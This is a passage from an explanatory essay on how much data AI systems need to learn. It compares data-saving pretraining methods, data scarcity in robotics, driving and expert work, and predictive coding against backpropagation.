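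To fix this, they searched for the best learning rate and weight decay at 110 combinations of model size, dataset size and number of epochs, then fitted formulas that a developer can apply to larger runs. The best weight decay rises with model size and the number of epochs and falls with the amount of text. They also added the number of models in an ensemble to the scaling law. The new recipe lowered the loss to 3.27 with no more text and the same 10¹⁹ FLOP, and to just under 3.20 with ten times as much computation.

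Ensembles were needed as well as better settings, because single models with adjusted weight decay still got worse eventually, though only at a higher level of computation. Past a certain point, the recipe keeps the model size and number of epochs almost unchanged and uses extra computation to train more models.

Another advantage of ensembles is that their members can train at the same time. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) examined models with 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that reaching the best result possible with unlimited computation can take an impractical number of sequential updates. A developer with a deadline can't remove that delay just by buying more chips. The study also found that batch size, which earlier work had mostly ignored, considerably affects the loss a developer can reach.

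### What if the text costs money?

The number of worthwhile passes also depends on the cost of another token. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) fits a law with separate penalties for too small a model, too little training and overfitting. The law predicted the results of larger training runs better than five competing formulas in 16 of 18 tests, which covered language, images and physics simulations.

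Bryant and Liu then worked out how a developer should divide a fixed budget between buying text and training on it. They measure the price of a token in FLOP, as with δ in the earlier budget formula. The whole budget is worth about 10²² FLOP.

| Price of a token, in FLOP | Distinct tokens | Epochs | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 320 billion | 1 | 5.2 billion | 2.14 |
| 10¹⁰ | 120 billion | 2.7 | 4.4 billion | 2.14 |
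| 10¹² | 6.3 billion | 80 | 1.2 billion | 2.30 |
| 10¹³ | 860 million | 1,250 | 210 million | 2.66 |

These figures are illustrative, because Bryant and Liu chose the size of the overfitting penalty themselves. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, as assumed earlier, the last row works out to $10 per million tokens. The specialist who writes for $100 an hour costs about ten thousand times more per word.

Much of the apparent conflict between the 1,250 epochs and Lovelace and colleagues' warning against repetition comes from a difference in what the two teams measured. Bryant and Liu recorded the lowest loss at any point during training, so further passes could not worsen a model's result, while Lovelace and colleagues recorded the loss at the end.

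### A race to learn slowly

*NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), a public competition run by the research group Q Labs, gives every entrant the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. One track limits entrants to an hour on a single machine with eight H100 chips, which Q Labs says is about 100 times the computation of a baseline model that reads the text once. Another track has practically no limit on computation.

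Q Labs announced that by 19 March, three weeks after the start, an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total did as well as the baseline would have done with a billion tokens, a tenfold data saving. The ensemble trained for about 44 hours on two of the eight-chip machines, using roughly 8,800 times the computation of the baseline on 100 million tokens. To learn from a billion tokens, the baseline would need between 10 and 100 times its original computation, depending on whether it also grew in size. The ensemble therefore used roughly 90 to 900 times as much computation as the baseline would need to reach the same result with ten times the data.

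Entrants to the one-hour track also found improvements that needed hardly any extra computation. Between late February and late April they lowered the loss from 3.402 to 3.195, beating the 3.264 that an ensemble of eight models had taken almost seven hours to reach at the start of the contest. Most of the changes were modest, such as shuffling the text before every epoch, averaging the parameters from several moments in training, or passing each prediction through some layers of the network more than once.

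Training every member of an ensemble from scratch is wasteful, because each one has to relearn the basics. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) got many models from a few training runs. They periodically raised the learning rate to move the model away from its current solution, then lowered it so that the model settled into a different one, and saved a copy each time. Each new copy was also trained to match the probabilities that the previous copy gave to every possible next token. Those probabilities carry more information than the text itself. After "she poured the", the text might continue with "tea", but the previous copy's probabilities also show that "coffee" was likely and "piano" wasn't.

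Finally, the method uses a small amount of held-out text to set the weight of each copy's predictions. The best combination of eight copies included some that were mediocre on their own but made up for the errors of others.

| Method, with 100 million tokens | Total epochs | Loss | Data saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | 10 times |
| q0 | 256 | 3.003 | 12 times |
| q0, longer training | 960 | 2.987 | 12.9 times |

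q0 needed only about 56 epochs to match the eight separate models, so it saved computation as well as text. After that, improvements became expensive. Nearly four times as many epochs raised the data saving from 12 to 12.9. On three tests of science questions and everyday physical reasoning, Mandal and colleagues estimate an average saving of 16 times.

The best q0 result at 256 epochs combines 128 copies, which must all process every token when the model is in use. Sixteen copies do almost as well. Distillation could probably reduce the number of copies to one, as it did for Kim and colleagues, but Mandal and colleagues didn't try it.

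### Getting new exercises from old text

Repeating text might do less harm if each pass were different, as happens when training a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, while a diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a passage. Different tokens are hidden on each pass, so one passage can supply a very large number of prediction tasks.

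Two 2025 papers, by Ni and colleagues and by Prabhudesai and colleagues, reported that diffusion models overtake ordinary ones when both repeat a small dataset many times. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with 257-million-parameter models and 100 million tokens. With standard weight decay, the diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. Strong weight decay improved these to 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound on the model's true loss, so the ordinary model isn't necessarily better. But most of the apparent advantage of diffusion had come from comparing it with a model that was overfitting badly.

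Hiding tokens still helps a little. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token from both the intact text and a copy with some tokens hidden at random. This lowered the loss at every model size they tried, and on 200 to 400 million tokens it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. It roughly doubles the computation in each update. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) treats this and other alterations of the text as ways to give an ordinary model the varied views that a diffusion model gets. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse networks, in which many of the parameters are zero, make better use of limited text.

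A model can also write new passages based on the old ones. The LessWrong post discussed earlier describes synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025. Their method pairs documents on similar subjects, trains a model to write one when given the other, and then uses that model to generate new documents from the whole collection. Two articles about the same discovery may share an idea that neither states directly, and ordinary training never processes them together. The generated documents keep the subject but change the angle, genre or amount of detail.

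Yang and colleagues tested this method on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, in runs of up to a trillion tokens. Training on 20 times more distinct text improved question answering compared with repeating the original text, and the method achieved up to about 60% of that improvement. The final training runs processed equal numbers of tokens, but the method also needs computation to find the pairs, train the writing model and generate the documents.

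One of the methods that need the least compute starts by training on data that isn't language. The LessWrong post reports that Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model to predict cellular automata, which are grids of cells that repeatedly change state according to a rule about their neighbours. Each grid had a different random rule, so the model had to work out the rule from the beginning of the sequence to predict the rest well. Lee and colleagues then trained the model on ordinary text.

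After training on about 160 million tokens of automata data, the model learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one that started from scratch. It also did better than a model first trained on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Resetting the model's attention layers, which select the earlier tokens relevant to the next prediction, removed most of the benefit. The model had apparently learned a general way to find rules in earlier tokens, which also helped with language.

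This warm-up saves both text and computation, the kind of gain people hope for from a brain-like algorithm, though the gain is small. It may not add much to the other methods. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) points out that it competes with repetition and ensembles for the same computation. Earlier studies of such warm-ups had not explicitly compared them, at equal computation, when text is scarce and when it is plentiful.

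### A child's worth of words

The Slowrun's 100 million tokens are close to BabyLM's limit of 100 million words, though a smaller BabyLM track allows only 10 million. BabyLM evaluates models mainly on tests such as telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, rather than on loss.

The contest's rules limit the number of training words but leave computation mostly unrestricted. After the 2024 contest, the organisers found that entries trained with more FLOP tended to score higher. Entrants with similar amounts of text had used different amounts of computation, so a high score didn't necessarily mean a better learning method. More recent contests have limited training to ten epochs, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), but there is still no limit on FLOP, so an entrant can use more computation by training a larger network or one that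 runs the same layers several times for each word.

The ten-epoch rule also excludes most of what the Slowrun teams did. The 2025 winner under this rule on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was a model that fills in hidden words. Its training program changes which words are hidden as the model improves. Other strong entries combined filling in gaps with predicting the next word, or used a form of diffusion. Much the same methods help with 100 million tokens of web text. None of the leading methods copies a procedure that neuroscientists have found in children's brains.

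BabyLM's training text also differs somewhat from what a child hears. Only 39% of the text in the first contest's collections resembled a child's experience, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes one of the additional tracks, in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. If the larger model was trained on trillions of tokens, it could pass on some of what it learned, so a word count for the small model alone would understate the data behind it. According to Choshen and colleagues, this year's contest adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese, which will test whether methods developed on English work in other languages.

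### Data saved against computation added

The next table lists the main results. Their baselines differ and several of the methods overlap, so the savings can't simply be multiplied together.

| Method | Data saved | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Four epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues | Almost 4 times | About the same as one pass over four times as much text |
| One 1.4-billion-parameter model with strong weight decay, Kim and colleagues | 2.1 times | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
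| Five such models, Kim and colleagues | 3.75 times | About 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| Extra training on text with gaps, Xu and colleagues | 1.3 times | About twice as much per update |
| Slowrun ensemble of March 2026, Q Labs | 10 times | 90 to 900 times more |
| q0 with 960 epochs, Mandal and colleagues | 12.9 times | 3.75 times as many epochs as q0 needs for 12 times |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | Up to 60% of the benefit of 20 times more text | Extra computation to write the new text |
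| Cellular automata | 1.4 to 1.6 times | Less than before |

Even the largest of these savings is small next to the human advantage. Llama 3.1 was trained on 75,000 times as many words as a person encounters. If developers could cut the text needed at Llama's scale by a factor of 12.9, the gap would still be about 5,800-fold. Counting a person's sensory experience as 100 billion tokens would reduce that gap to about 12-fold, so the conclusion depends heavily on whether sensory experience can substitute for text.

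Byrnes objects to using repetition in this comparison at all. Byrnes argues that when people replay a memory or imagine a conversation, they stop paying attention to the world, so this replaces new experience instead of adding to it. On this view, repeating data helps a developer who is short of text but doesn't explain how people learn. Byrnes is right that people can't add hundreds of extra passes to a lifetime of experience, but that doesn't mean they use little computation on each word, since the brain is always active.

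None of these experiments used as much computation per word as a person probably does. The longest q0 run took between 10²¹ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1 to 3 × 10¹³ for each distinct token. The central estimate for a person was 5 × 10¹⁵ per word, a few hundred times more. Existing methods might close some of the remaining gap with that much computation, but the recent trend isn't encouraging. If each further 3.75-fold increase in training raised the data saving by 7.5%, as the last one did, 300 times more computation would bring the saving only to about 18-fold. A much better result would then need a new method, whether or not it resembled the brain.

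Scale is the other large uncertainty. Apart from Muennighoff and colleagues' runs and the work on bootstrapped pretraining, most of these experiments used between 25 million and a few billion distinct tokens, thousands of times less than a frontier model. Baron and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for when a second model becomes a better use of computation than improving the first:

computation needed ≈ 1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9

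The formula for the amount of compute above which ensembles become useful was fitted to datasets of at most 400 million tokens. Extrapolated to the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3.1, it gives a threshold of 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 4,000 times the compute used to train Llama. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too high, a developer with trillions of tokens would have little use for ensembles at present. For a developer with a billion tokens, the threshold is about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which would cost $1,800 at the price assumed earlier.

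## Where outside web text is data scarce enough to matter?

Language models can learn from text that people have written for other reasons. In many other fields, someone has to produce each training example, using equipment or expertise that costs money. In those fields, a method that saves data is more likely to be worth its extra computation.

### Robots

Epoch estimated the public stock of usable text at 300 trillion tokens. Potter (2026) explains in *How to Train Your Robot* that roboticists have no comparable stock, so they make most of their own data, often by teleoperation. In teleoperation, a person uses controls to move a robot through a task, such as folding a shirt, while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. A model then learns to predict the next movement from the images, much as a language model predicts the next token.

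Every hour of this data takes an hour of a robot's time and an hour of a person's. The operator often can't feel what the robot is touching, so the recordings are a poor guide to delicate work. Potter understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful for training.

According to an opinion article in The Robot Report, teleoperation datasets are more than 100,000 times smaller than those used to train language models. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* notes that the company Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours in a year for its first model. At first sight, catching up with text at that pace would take tens to hundreds of thousands of years.

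Such estimates depend on the number of tokens assumed per hour of robot data. The next table uses Epoch's rate for video, 30 tokens per second. The Beijing figure comes from Zhang (2026), *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*, and the NVIDIA figure comes from O'Shei (2026), *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*.

| Collection | Hours | Tokens, at 30 per second | Llama 3.1's text, compared with this |
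|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, one year of robot data | 10,000 | 1.1 billion | 14,000 times more |
| Beijing training centre, 150 robots | 30,000 | 3.2 billion | 4,600 times more |
| NVIDIA, recordings of people, public part | 100,000 | 11 billion | 1,400 times more |
| NVIDIA, full collection | 1 million | 108 billion | 140 times more |

The last column shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much data robots need. In a discussion reported by 虎嗅网 in *具身智能数据竞争转向效率* (2026), Chinese robotics specialists said that the industry's talk of a "million hours" mostly comes from converting text tokens in this way. Nobody can yet confirm or refute the target.

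Measured in hours, the gap is much smaller than the 75,000-fold gap in words. Patel's count of 200 million words assumes that a person is awake for about 100,000 hours before adulthood, so NVIDIA's full collection is about as long as ten childhoods. But those recordings haven't produced a robot as capable as one adult. Patel says in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that an adult can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours.

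This is partly because the recordings leave out much of what a child experiences. NVIDIA filmed people from their own point of view and tracked their heads and hands. As O'Shei explains, video of a hand doesn't show the forces in a robot's joints, what its sensors would detect or how far its wrist can turn. The recordings may also be too alike. According to 财新网's *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈 行业探索多样化采集* (2026), the training data for many robot models covers too few kinds of situation.

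Even simple footage is expensive. An unnamed expert quoted in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* estimates that an hour costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for training. At seven yuan to the dollar and 30 tokens per second, that is roughly $800 to $1,060 per million tokens. The compute-heavy method in the first section's example broke even when data cost $9 per million tokens, so a roboticist should take a similar method that needs a thousandth of the data and ten times the computation.

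Roboticists already make this kind of trade, most successfully with simulation. The company Figure had a virtual copy of its robot attempt to walk millions of times in a physics simulator, and the resulting program also worked on the real robot. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* reports that Figure got years of simulated practice in a few hours. A simulator can model a foot on a hard floor fairly well, but a hand pushing a button through a stiff buttonhole is much harder to model.

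Simulation can also multiply human demonstrations. A system described in MIT's *Simulation-based pipeline tailors training data for dexterous robots* turns a few dozen demonstrations, recorded with a virtual reality headset, into nearly 3,000 simulated ones fitted to a particular robot's arms and hands. The specialists in 虎嗅网's discussion would use simulation mainly for failures and for places where data is hard to collect, such as nuclear power stations.

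Two recent results suggest that a robot with the right preparation needs very little data for each new task. Koetsier's *Teaching robots like humans* describes a robot at Imperial College London that learned 1,000 tasks in 24 hours, or less than a minute and a half per task, from one demonstration each. Koetsier's *Rhoda AI* reports the company's claim that training first on internet video cut the robot data it needs from over 10,000 hours to between 8 and 10. The Imperial team also relied on simulation, so neither robot learned from a handful of samples alone. Both replaced scarce robot data with plentiful data and computation, which saves money on operators. But the replacement isn't always complete, and EconoTimes notes that EgoScale, a project that reported gains from videos of people, still needed matched demonstrations by people and robots, followed by further training on robot data.

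### Driving

Patel's best-known comparison is between a self-driving car and a teenager, who can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if we count the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience, Patel says, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times more data.

Waymo's cars had covered more than 300 million miles without a driver by late October, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). Tesla's customers had driven over 10 billion miles by May with its Full Self-Driving software, which a person has to supervise, according to 一电快讯's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026).

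But a network doesn't necessarily learn from every mile its fleet drives. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Waymo models on 447,000 hours of driving, or 5.6 million miles. They used only miles driven by human safety drivers and excluded autonomous ones. The next table compares these amounts with a teenager's experience, assuming the two fleets averaged 30 miles per hour.

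| What we count | Hours | Compared with 20 hours of lessons | Compared with 16 years awake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving in Waymo's study | 447,000 | 22,000 times more | 5 times more |
| Waymo's driverless miles | 10 million | 500,000 times more | 110 times more |
| Tesla's supervised miles | 330 million | 17 million times more | 3,700 times more |

Only the last row supports Patel's estimate, and only if Tesla learns from every mile. The first row probably understates how much data Waymo needs, because the models in that study predicted and planned movements from a description of the scene, after other networks had already learned to find the cars and pedestrians in the sensor data. The human advantage in driving could range from modest to enormous, depending on what counts as a sample.

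Byrnes prefers a comparison that gives the machine the same preparation as a human. Nobody can train a general learning algorithm on the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, give it 30 hours of driving and get a competent driver. Byrnes argues that if anyone could, they would have done so, since it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do. This is a good reason to think something besides experience is missing, but it doesn't show whether that is an algorithm or a much larger network.

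Driving might require a larger network, because the car's onboard computer limits the network's size. 刘 (2026) reports in *公开披露不足8个月，特斯拉AI4.5芯片项目被曝取消！中国车主仍在等待FSD* that each chip in Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory. At four bits per parameter, that holds at most 32 billion parameters, while the brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. Under the Chinchilla law, a network's small size adds error that more data cannot remove. If driving follows a similar law, Tesla may be collecting billions of miles of data to make up for a network that is too small.

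Memory speed may limit the network even more than memory capacity. A car has to react many times a second, and for each reaction the chip must read the network's parameters from memory. A network that fills 16 gigabytes and runs ten times a second requires reading 160 gigabytes per second. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in November that this limit would have made it hard for a planned chip with 32 gigabytes to use all of its memory, according to IT之家's *特斯拉AI4.5芯片有望明年推出，马斯克称内存太贵，从32GB降到24GB* (2026). Tesla has since scrapped that chip, as The Information reported in *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles*. Musk has also said that the previous generation of hardware, whose memory is eight times slower than Hardware 4's, can't support unsupervised driving.

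So hardware clearly limits Tesla's older cars. The case that it limits newer ones is weaker. Musk maintains that Hardware 4 is enough for better-than-human driving, though he also has a commercial reason to reassure people who own cars with it. A company can also get around some of the limit by distilling a large network into a small one, a method Waymo uses and describes in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

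Waymo's scaling study suggests that data is the tighter constraint for driving models. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for the same training computation, the best language model is about 50 times larger than the best driving model, so a driving model gains more from extra examples than from extra parameters. They suspect this is because driving data is so repetitive that a model needs a lot of it to encounter less common situations. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) found something similar on a smaller public dataset from Waymo, where doubling the number of parameters beyond a certain size improved accuracy by only 2% and the model began to overfit.

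These studies make it hard to blame everything on the car's hardware, but they don't settle the matter, because they measured the best use of a training budget rather than the best network a car could run. Baniodeh and colleagues expect the best model size to grow 1.5 times as fast as the dataset as budgets grow, so a network could eventually become too large for the car's computer.

Even if data is what limits self-driving, ordinary miles are plentiful. Tesla's fleet was covering about 29 million miles a day in April, enough to add another 10 billion within a year, and its customers pay for the cars. Musk once said that safe unsupervised driving would need about 10 billion miles, yet by December Tesla's robotaxis had driven only 10 million autonomous miles, some of them possibly supervised (Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Waymo has driven thirty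 times as far with no driver after far less driving overall, though it also uses laser sensors, radar and detailed maps.

Peng Pai, co-founder of a robotics company, said in 虎嗅网's discussion that a model may learn almost nothing from a hundred kilometres on an empty road at midday. In Peng's example, more useful data may come from a single plastic bag at a market crossroads in the morning rush, because the cameras and the laser sensor may give conflicting readings about whether there is an obstacle. Waymo looks for such cases in simulation, where it has driven tens of billions of miles. By the earlier way of counting, these miles add computation but no new samples from the road.

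### Professional work

A language model trained on every public contract still may not write a good one. Developers improve it with reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score the model's attempts. A test program can score a programming task, but no program can check whether a report on a proposed merger is sound, so a lawyer writes a rubric listing what a good report should contain and how many points each item is worth. Another model can then use the rubric to score every attempt.

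Specialists also have to write worked examples, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model sometimes gets right. Suppose a model succeeds at a task once in 10,000 attempts. If it makes 1,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that all of them fail, leaving no success to reinforce. If worked examples first raise its success rate to once in 100, 1,000 attempts will produce about ten successes.

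The attempts cost much less than the lawyer's time. If a rubric takes five hours at $100 an hour, it costs $500. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and an attempt is 10,000 tokens long, generating 1,000 attempts and training on them takes 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which costs $8 at the price assumed earlier. Even if generating text uses the chips several times less efficiently than training does, the developer would save money by making ten times as many attempts if that halved the number of rubrics it needed.

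Patel puts the number of experts at hundreds for each skill, even one as narrow as converting old documents into polished Word files. The companies that supply this material also build environments for models to practise in, and Patel expects their combined revenue to grow soon from billions of dollars a year to tens of billions. Patel doesn't break this figure down, so it isn't clear how much is spent on rubrics and how much on software.

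This spending is weaker evidence of poor sample efficiency than it looks. A junior lawyer learns the habits of one firm in one country, while a developer wants a single model that satisfies every firm, and some of those hundreds of experts provide that variety. But the spending does show that data from experts is scarce enough to matter, because developers pay a lot for it even though they can use the whole web for free.

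The first developer to pay for data may also help its rivals. Patel argues that competitors can train on a model's public answers, and that this helps explain why open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones.

### Learning on the job

Some data is scarce because very little of it can exist. A new employee soon learns that one client hates long emails and that the March figures always arrive late. Nobody outside the office has written this down, so a hundred trillion more tokens of web text wouldn't include it.

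A model can use such facts without any training if someone puts them in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. One clear example may be enough. Similarly, Waymo keeps its maps up to date and supplies them to the driving program as another input, so a car can deal with a new road layout without anyone retraining the network.

The alternative is to change the parameters by training the model further on the office's documents. This can take less computation in the long run. Reading a million tokens of past work at the start of a session takes 2N FLOP per token, and four passes of training take 24N, so training is cheaper after 12 sessions. (A server can store the results of the reading and reuse them, which would delay that point.)

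The harder problem is that an office doesn't produce much text. When Kim and colleagues gave a Llama model further training in mathematics, they used 4 billion tokens. An office of 50 people who each write 2,000 words a day would need more than a century to write that much. Lovelace and colleagues fitted a law in which overfitting gets worse as parameters per distinct token increase. Llama 3.1 had about 0.03 parameters for each token of its training text, but would have 405,000 for each token of a million-token archive. The law describes models trained from scratch, and developers can reduce overfitting by training only a small set of added parameters, but they would still have few examples to train on.

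Context works well for facts and instructions but less well for skills that take practice. An apprentice can read a good description of how to calm an angry customer and still do it badly. A model also loses what it works out during a session unless the software saves it as notes. So a method that could safely change a model's parameters after a few examples would be valuable even to a developer with unlimited text.

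Pooling data can help when many users have the same problem. The specialists in 虎嗅网's discussion want deployed robots to send back a record of each failure, with its cause and how the robot recovered. If a thousand robots each fail once a day, the company gets a thousand examples a day, but only one from any particular kitchen.

### Spreading the cost over copies

Scarce data matters less than these prices suggest because, as Patel points out, a developer can spread the cost of training over many copies of a model.

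Suppose 200 specialists each spend 500 hours teaching a model one skill, at $100 an hour. The total of $10 million is far more than an employer would spend training one person, but if the model saves $50 each time it does the task, it pays for itself after 200,000 uses. A common office task might reach that number in a day. A model that could learn the skill from a thousandth of the material would cost $10,000 to teach and pay for itself after 200 uses. This would save the developer about $10 million on the common task but change little else. Sample efficiency matters more for a task that people need done only 5,000 times, because the total savings of $250,000 would cover the cost of teaching the 
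second model but not the first.

Patel says that much white-collar work is common enough for data-hungry training to work, and the revenues of AI companies suggest the same. Nobody knows how much white-collar work is too rare for it. Patel thinks software engineering is one of the jobs that regularly involve problems far from any training data, and would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now.

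Copying is less useful in robotics. A movement recorded with one kind of gripper may be useless for another, and the Beijing centre collects data on 40 different robot configurations. EconoTimes reports that footage made for one customer can be hard to sell to the next. The cost of a demonstration may therefore be spread over one robot model or one factory instead of the whole industry.

Even perfect copying doesn't help if the task changes before the training is finished. In the example, 500 hours is about three months of full-time work, so the specialists could never catch up with a task that changed every month. Driving through roadworks may be such a task. In November, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides across the United States after repeated incidents in construction zones led California's regulators to intervene (Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).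 Waymo had some examples to learn from, since the data in Baniodeh and colleagues' study included construction zones. But each zone has its own arrangement of cones and closed lanes, and a human driver usually copes with a new one the first time. The incidents alone don't show that more data would have prevented them.

Slow results are even harder to work around. When a model is learning to choose research projects or job candidates, it may take a year to see whether a choice was good. Reinforcement learning would need hundreds of attempts at each decision, and a company with one vacancy can't hire hundreds of people to see who does best. It can ask experienced managers to score the model's choices immediately, but the model then learns to make choices that managers like. If the managers' judgement is poor, neither more scores nor more computation will correct it.

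## Have brain-like algorithms saved data, computation or both?

Researchers have tested several learning methods modelled on the brain on small amounts of data. Some have done well, but only on narrow tasks, and the papers often leave out how much computation the methods used.

### Predictive coding

Developers train almost all neural networks by backpropagation. After each prediction, the training program works back from the output, one layer at a time, to find how much each connection contributed to the error. Adjusting a connection near the input therefore requires information from every later layer. Neuroscientists widely doubt that the brain learns this way, because changes in a synapse's strength seem to depend only on the activity of nearby neurons.

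Predictive coding, which began as a theory of the retina and later became a theory of the cortex, needs only local information. Each layer of the network predicts the activity of the next. During training, the program fixes the first layer to the input and the last layer to the correct answer. It then adjusts the activity of the layers in between over many small steps to minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. The connections change only after the activity has settled, each by an amount that depends on the activity on one side of it and the error on the other.

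In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue that letting neural activity settle before changing the weights prevents new learning from damaging old knowledge. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound but keep expecting the smell.

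The simplest network for this has one neuron for the sight of the river, one hidden neuron, and two output neurons for the sound and the smell. Every connection starts with a strength of 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. Working through one update by hand, without any nonlinear steps, gives these expectations:

| | Sound (should be 0) | Smell (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
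| After one update by backpropagation | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| After one update by predictive coding | 0.85 | 0.97 |

With backpropagation, only the sound prediction has an error, so the update weakens the two connections that lead to it. The smell prediction also depends on the first connection, so it falls by 0.20. In predictive coding, the hidden neuron first settles from 1 to 2/3, a compromise between the input and the two correct answers. At that level the network would predict too little smell, so the update strengthens the smell connection while weakening the other two. The sound prediction improves more slowly at this learning rate, but the damage to the smell prediction is only a sixth of the improvement in the sound, compared with more than half for backpropagation.

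Song and colleagues compared predictive coding with backpropagation on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small greyscale training images of clothing in ten categories. Predictive coding made fewer errors when there were fewer images in each category, and it also did better when the network learned from one image at a time or alternated between two tasks. Its advantage was especially large when the researchers kept reshuffling half the labels, so that the network had to correct some of its knowledge and keep the rest.

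These networks had only 32 neurons in each hidden layer. Song and colleagues explain that the best networks for this dataset are so large that they exceed 95% accuracy with either method, which would leave no difference to measure. So a developer with an easy task and enough computation might get the same benefit from a bigger network. The tests also compared error rates, which don't directly measure how much less data a method needs.

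### What settling costs

By the counting rule used for language models, backpropagation takes about 6N FLOP per image in a simple network with N parameters. Each settling step in predictive coding takes about 4N, because the program has to calculate every layer's prediction and pass the errors back. The final change to the connections takes another 2N. Song and colleagues allowed up to 128 settling steps, though in most tasks the activity settled after about 60. Sixty steps and the final change take 242N, about 40 times as much as backpropagation. To use no more computation than backpropagation, predictive coding would have to reach the same accuracy with about one-fortieth as many image presentations. Song and colleagues acknowledge that settling takes a lot of computation.

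Predictive coding can change the connections after every settling step instead of only at the end. Each step then takes about 6N operations, the same as one update by backpropagation. Song and colleagues tested this with a larger network on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of things such as cars and birds. Both methods made 16 updates on each batch of images, so they did roughly the same amount of arithmetic, and predictive coding performed better. This is the study's best evidence that predictive coding can save data without using more computation. But making 16 updates in a row on the same batch is an unusual way to use backpropagation, and may not be the best use of that much computation.

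Deeper networks are harder to train with predictive coding. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, found two reasons. In an ordinary predictive coding network, activity can shrink towards zero or explode as it passes through many layers, and settling becomes slower. Settling is like walking downhill to the bottom of a valley. In a deep network the valley is long and narrow, so the program has to take small steps to avoid bouncing between the sides, and it needs many of them to travel along the floor.

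They solved the first problem by rescaling the signals between layers, which let them train networks with up to 128 layers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the networks reached about 98% accuracy in five passes through the data, five times faster than the previous benchmark for predictive coding. On Fashion-MNIST they reached about 89% in fewer than 15 passes. Both datasets are easy, and the experiments tested whether such deep networks could learn at all, so the results don't show a data saving over backpropagation.

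Innocenti and colleagues used as many settling steps as hidden layers. With 128 steps, training on an image takes about 86 times as much arithmetic as it does with backpropagation. Doubling the depth roughly doubles both the number of parameters and the number of steps, so the arithmetic per image roughly quadruples, while with backpropagation it only doubles. Using a single settling step made the results worse, particularly in deep networks. The researchers left it to future work to determine whether their method could save computation or memory.

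They also proved that, in a simplified linear network much wider than it is deep, their method computes the same changes as backpropagation, so settling adds computation without any benefit. The match held at the start of training but broke down later, and their deepest network was too narrow for the result to apply. The result therefore doesn't prove that the advantage disappears at scale, but it is a reason to check, because one way to make a brain-like method work in large networks is to make it behave more like backpropagation.

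In the doctoral thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, Innocenti (2025) writes that researchers have not consistently observed the claimed benefits of predictive coding, such as faster training. The main challenge has been scaling it to large image datasets such as ImageNet, let alone to language models trained on trillions of tokens.

More recent work tries to remove the extra computation. *Faster Predictive Coding Networks via Better Initialization* (2026) starts the activity closer to where it will settle, so that a round of training takes fewer steps than the network has layers. It reports computational efficiency comparable to backpropagation. If that holds for large networks, any data saving would require almost no extra computation.

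Another approach is to use hardware that settles physically. Song and colleagues compare their network to a machine of rods and springs, which comes to rest without anyone calculating the forces. An analog circuit could settle in a similar way, with every layer changing at once. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) argues for dedicated hardware and notes that researchers still debate whether the method has any computational advantage. Such a chip could save time and energy, but the developer would have to build it first, and it would not reduce the number of examples needed.

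### Two hours of Atari

Predictive coding copies a proposed brain mechanism, whereas model-based reinforcement learning copies the more general ability to imagine what an action would lead to before trying it. The programs below learn by ordinary backpropagation, so only their strategy is brain-like.

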